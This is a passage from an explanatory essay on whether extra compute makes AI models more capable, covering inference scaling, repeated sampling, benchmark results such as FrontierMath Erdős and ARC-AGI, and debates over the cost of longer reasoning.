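Alexander also suggested that more hardware might make a mind cleverer as well as faster. One of his reasons was that bigger brains go with greater intelligence, both across species and among people. Among people, the link is weak. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. In a 2008 review of 172 studies with over 53,000 participants, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon found a similar average correlation, about 0.24, between intelligence test scores and speed at simple mental tasks.

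The two measures have about 6 percent of their variation in common, which is the square of their correlation. On a scale where most people score within 15 points of 100, someone whose speed is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average.

Even a strong correlation between speed and intelligence across people would be weak evidence about the effect of speeding up one mind. Good health or an efficient nervous system might make a person both quick and clever, in which case speed would be a sign of intelligence and not its cause. Timed tests also reward quickness directly. People's reaction times on these tasks mostly differ by less than a factor of two, so the studies can't show what a 200-fold speedup would do.

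A larger brain is also more like a larger model than a faster one, so the link between brain size and capability is no reason to expect the same network to give better answers on better chips. To test whether more thinking helps, researchers have to give the same mind more time and see whether its answers improve, which they can now do with AI.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published a chart of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, but removed the numbers from the compute axis. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord inferred the scale and estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that 100 times the inference compute had raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent.

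Repeated sampling uses the extra compute differently, by letting a model try a problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model 250 attempts at each of a set of real programming problems. It solved 56 percent at least once, compared with 15.9 percent in a single attempt. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

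chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If it has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program with automatic tests but hard for an essay. Brown's team found that, without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

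The formula also suggests why returns are so often logarithmic. With ten times as many attempts, a model can solve problems on which it succeeds a tenth as often. If about as many problems have success rates between 1 and 10 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the same holds for each lower tenfold range, then the model solves about the same number of new problems with every tenfold increase in attempts.

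The next table compares several results on a common basis. The ARC rows use figures the ARC Prize Foundation published when the models came out, and the Gemini row compares costs because Google didn't publish the compute.

| Test | Extra compute or cost | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, o1 (2024) | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Programming, repeated sampling (2024) | 250 times | 16% to 56% | 17 |
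| ARC-AGI-1, preview of OpenAI's o3 (2024) | 172 times | 76% to 88% | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro and its Deep Think mode (2025) | 95 times | 31% to 45% | 7 |

Models clearly do better when they work longer, but the size of the gain varies sixfold between these tests. The o3 figure is low partly because the model had already solved three-quarters of the puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that performance usually levels off as a model reasons for longer.

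In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such flattening in simulated cyberattacks. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. Models have plenty to do with extra tokens on tasks this long, but may not on a short puzzle.

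In other tests, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same amount to the success rate. Around 8 percent of its narrower cyber tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so a tester with a smaller budget would have concluded that the models couldn't do them. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reported that models also need to do more work on tasks that would take a human expert longer, and that newer models gain more from large budgets.

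More inference compute can't always replace a larger model. Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems in 2024. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped little, and using the same compute for training worked better. Vernor Vinge raised an extreme case when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight.

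A better model can also need fewer steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3's interactive environments. For this result, the model ran in the harness with OpenAI's own features for managing information.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Most benchmarks use problems that people have already solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked those he found most interesting and difficult. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a leading journal.

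Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. It resolved five conjectures in all.

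| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Erdős was working on it in 1931, when he was 18. Astra took 27 hours to produce its cheaper disproof.

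All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 cost of the benchmark run, but produced only two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison is rough because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but that attempt went over the $300 limit.

The successes were also very uneven. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them. Overall, it succeeded 14 times in about 190 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread across about 13 problems instead of five. Repetition helped with a few borderline problems, but most of the rest were apparently much too hard at these budgets.

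Some of the difficulty comes from having to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Astra may have found arguments that were too long for it to write out in Lean.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Comparing OpenAI's results with Astra's would require knowing how long OpenAI's system worked and how many attempts it made, because either a better model or a larger search could produce such a list.

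### What longer thinking costs

Ord argues that much of the recent progress has come from letting models reason for more steps. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with an earlier Claude model that he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much better the newer model did when both reasoned for the same length, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

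| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first of these, the newer model reasoned for up to 30 times as long, so each answer was about 30 times as expensive. Ord concluded that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. But the newer model learned to use that time during training. The older one might have done little better even if it had written 30 times as much, so part of the improvement Ord attributes to extra time also depends on a new skill.

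In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. A two-hour task therefore cost about 25 times as much as a 45-minute one ($240 instead of $10), although it was less than three times as long. Ord suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were too high, but correcting them would hardly change the ratio.

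Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the costs will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because distilled models do especially well on them.

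Prices for the most capable models fit both accounts, because the best available score had become more expensive for OpenAI's customers while a given score had become cheaper. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost about 60 percent more per task than the model it replaced and scored six points higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models. But it cost $3.26 a task, while Claude Fable 5.1, released the same week, cost $7.63 for the same score.

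Ord describes the cost of reaching a new level of performance, while Epoch AI describes the cost of matching a level that models have already reached. If a model needs 100 times the inference compute to go from 20 to 80 percent on a test, chips that improve 1.5-fold a year would take eleven years to make the higher score as cheap as the lower one was. At Epoch AI's rate, it would take two to three years, because developers also keep producing models that need fewer and cheaper steps.
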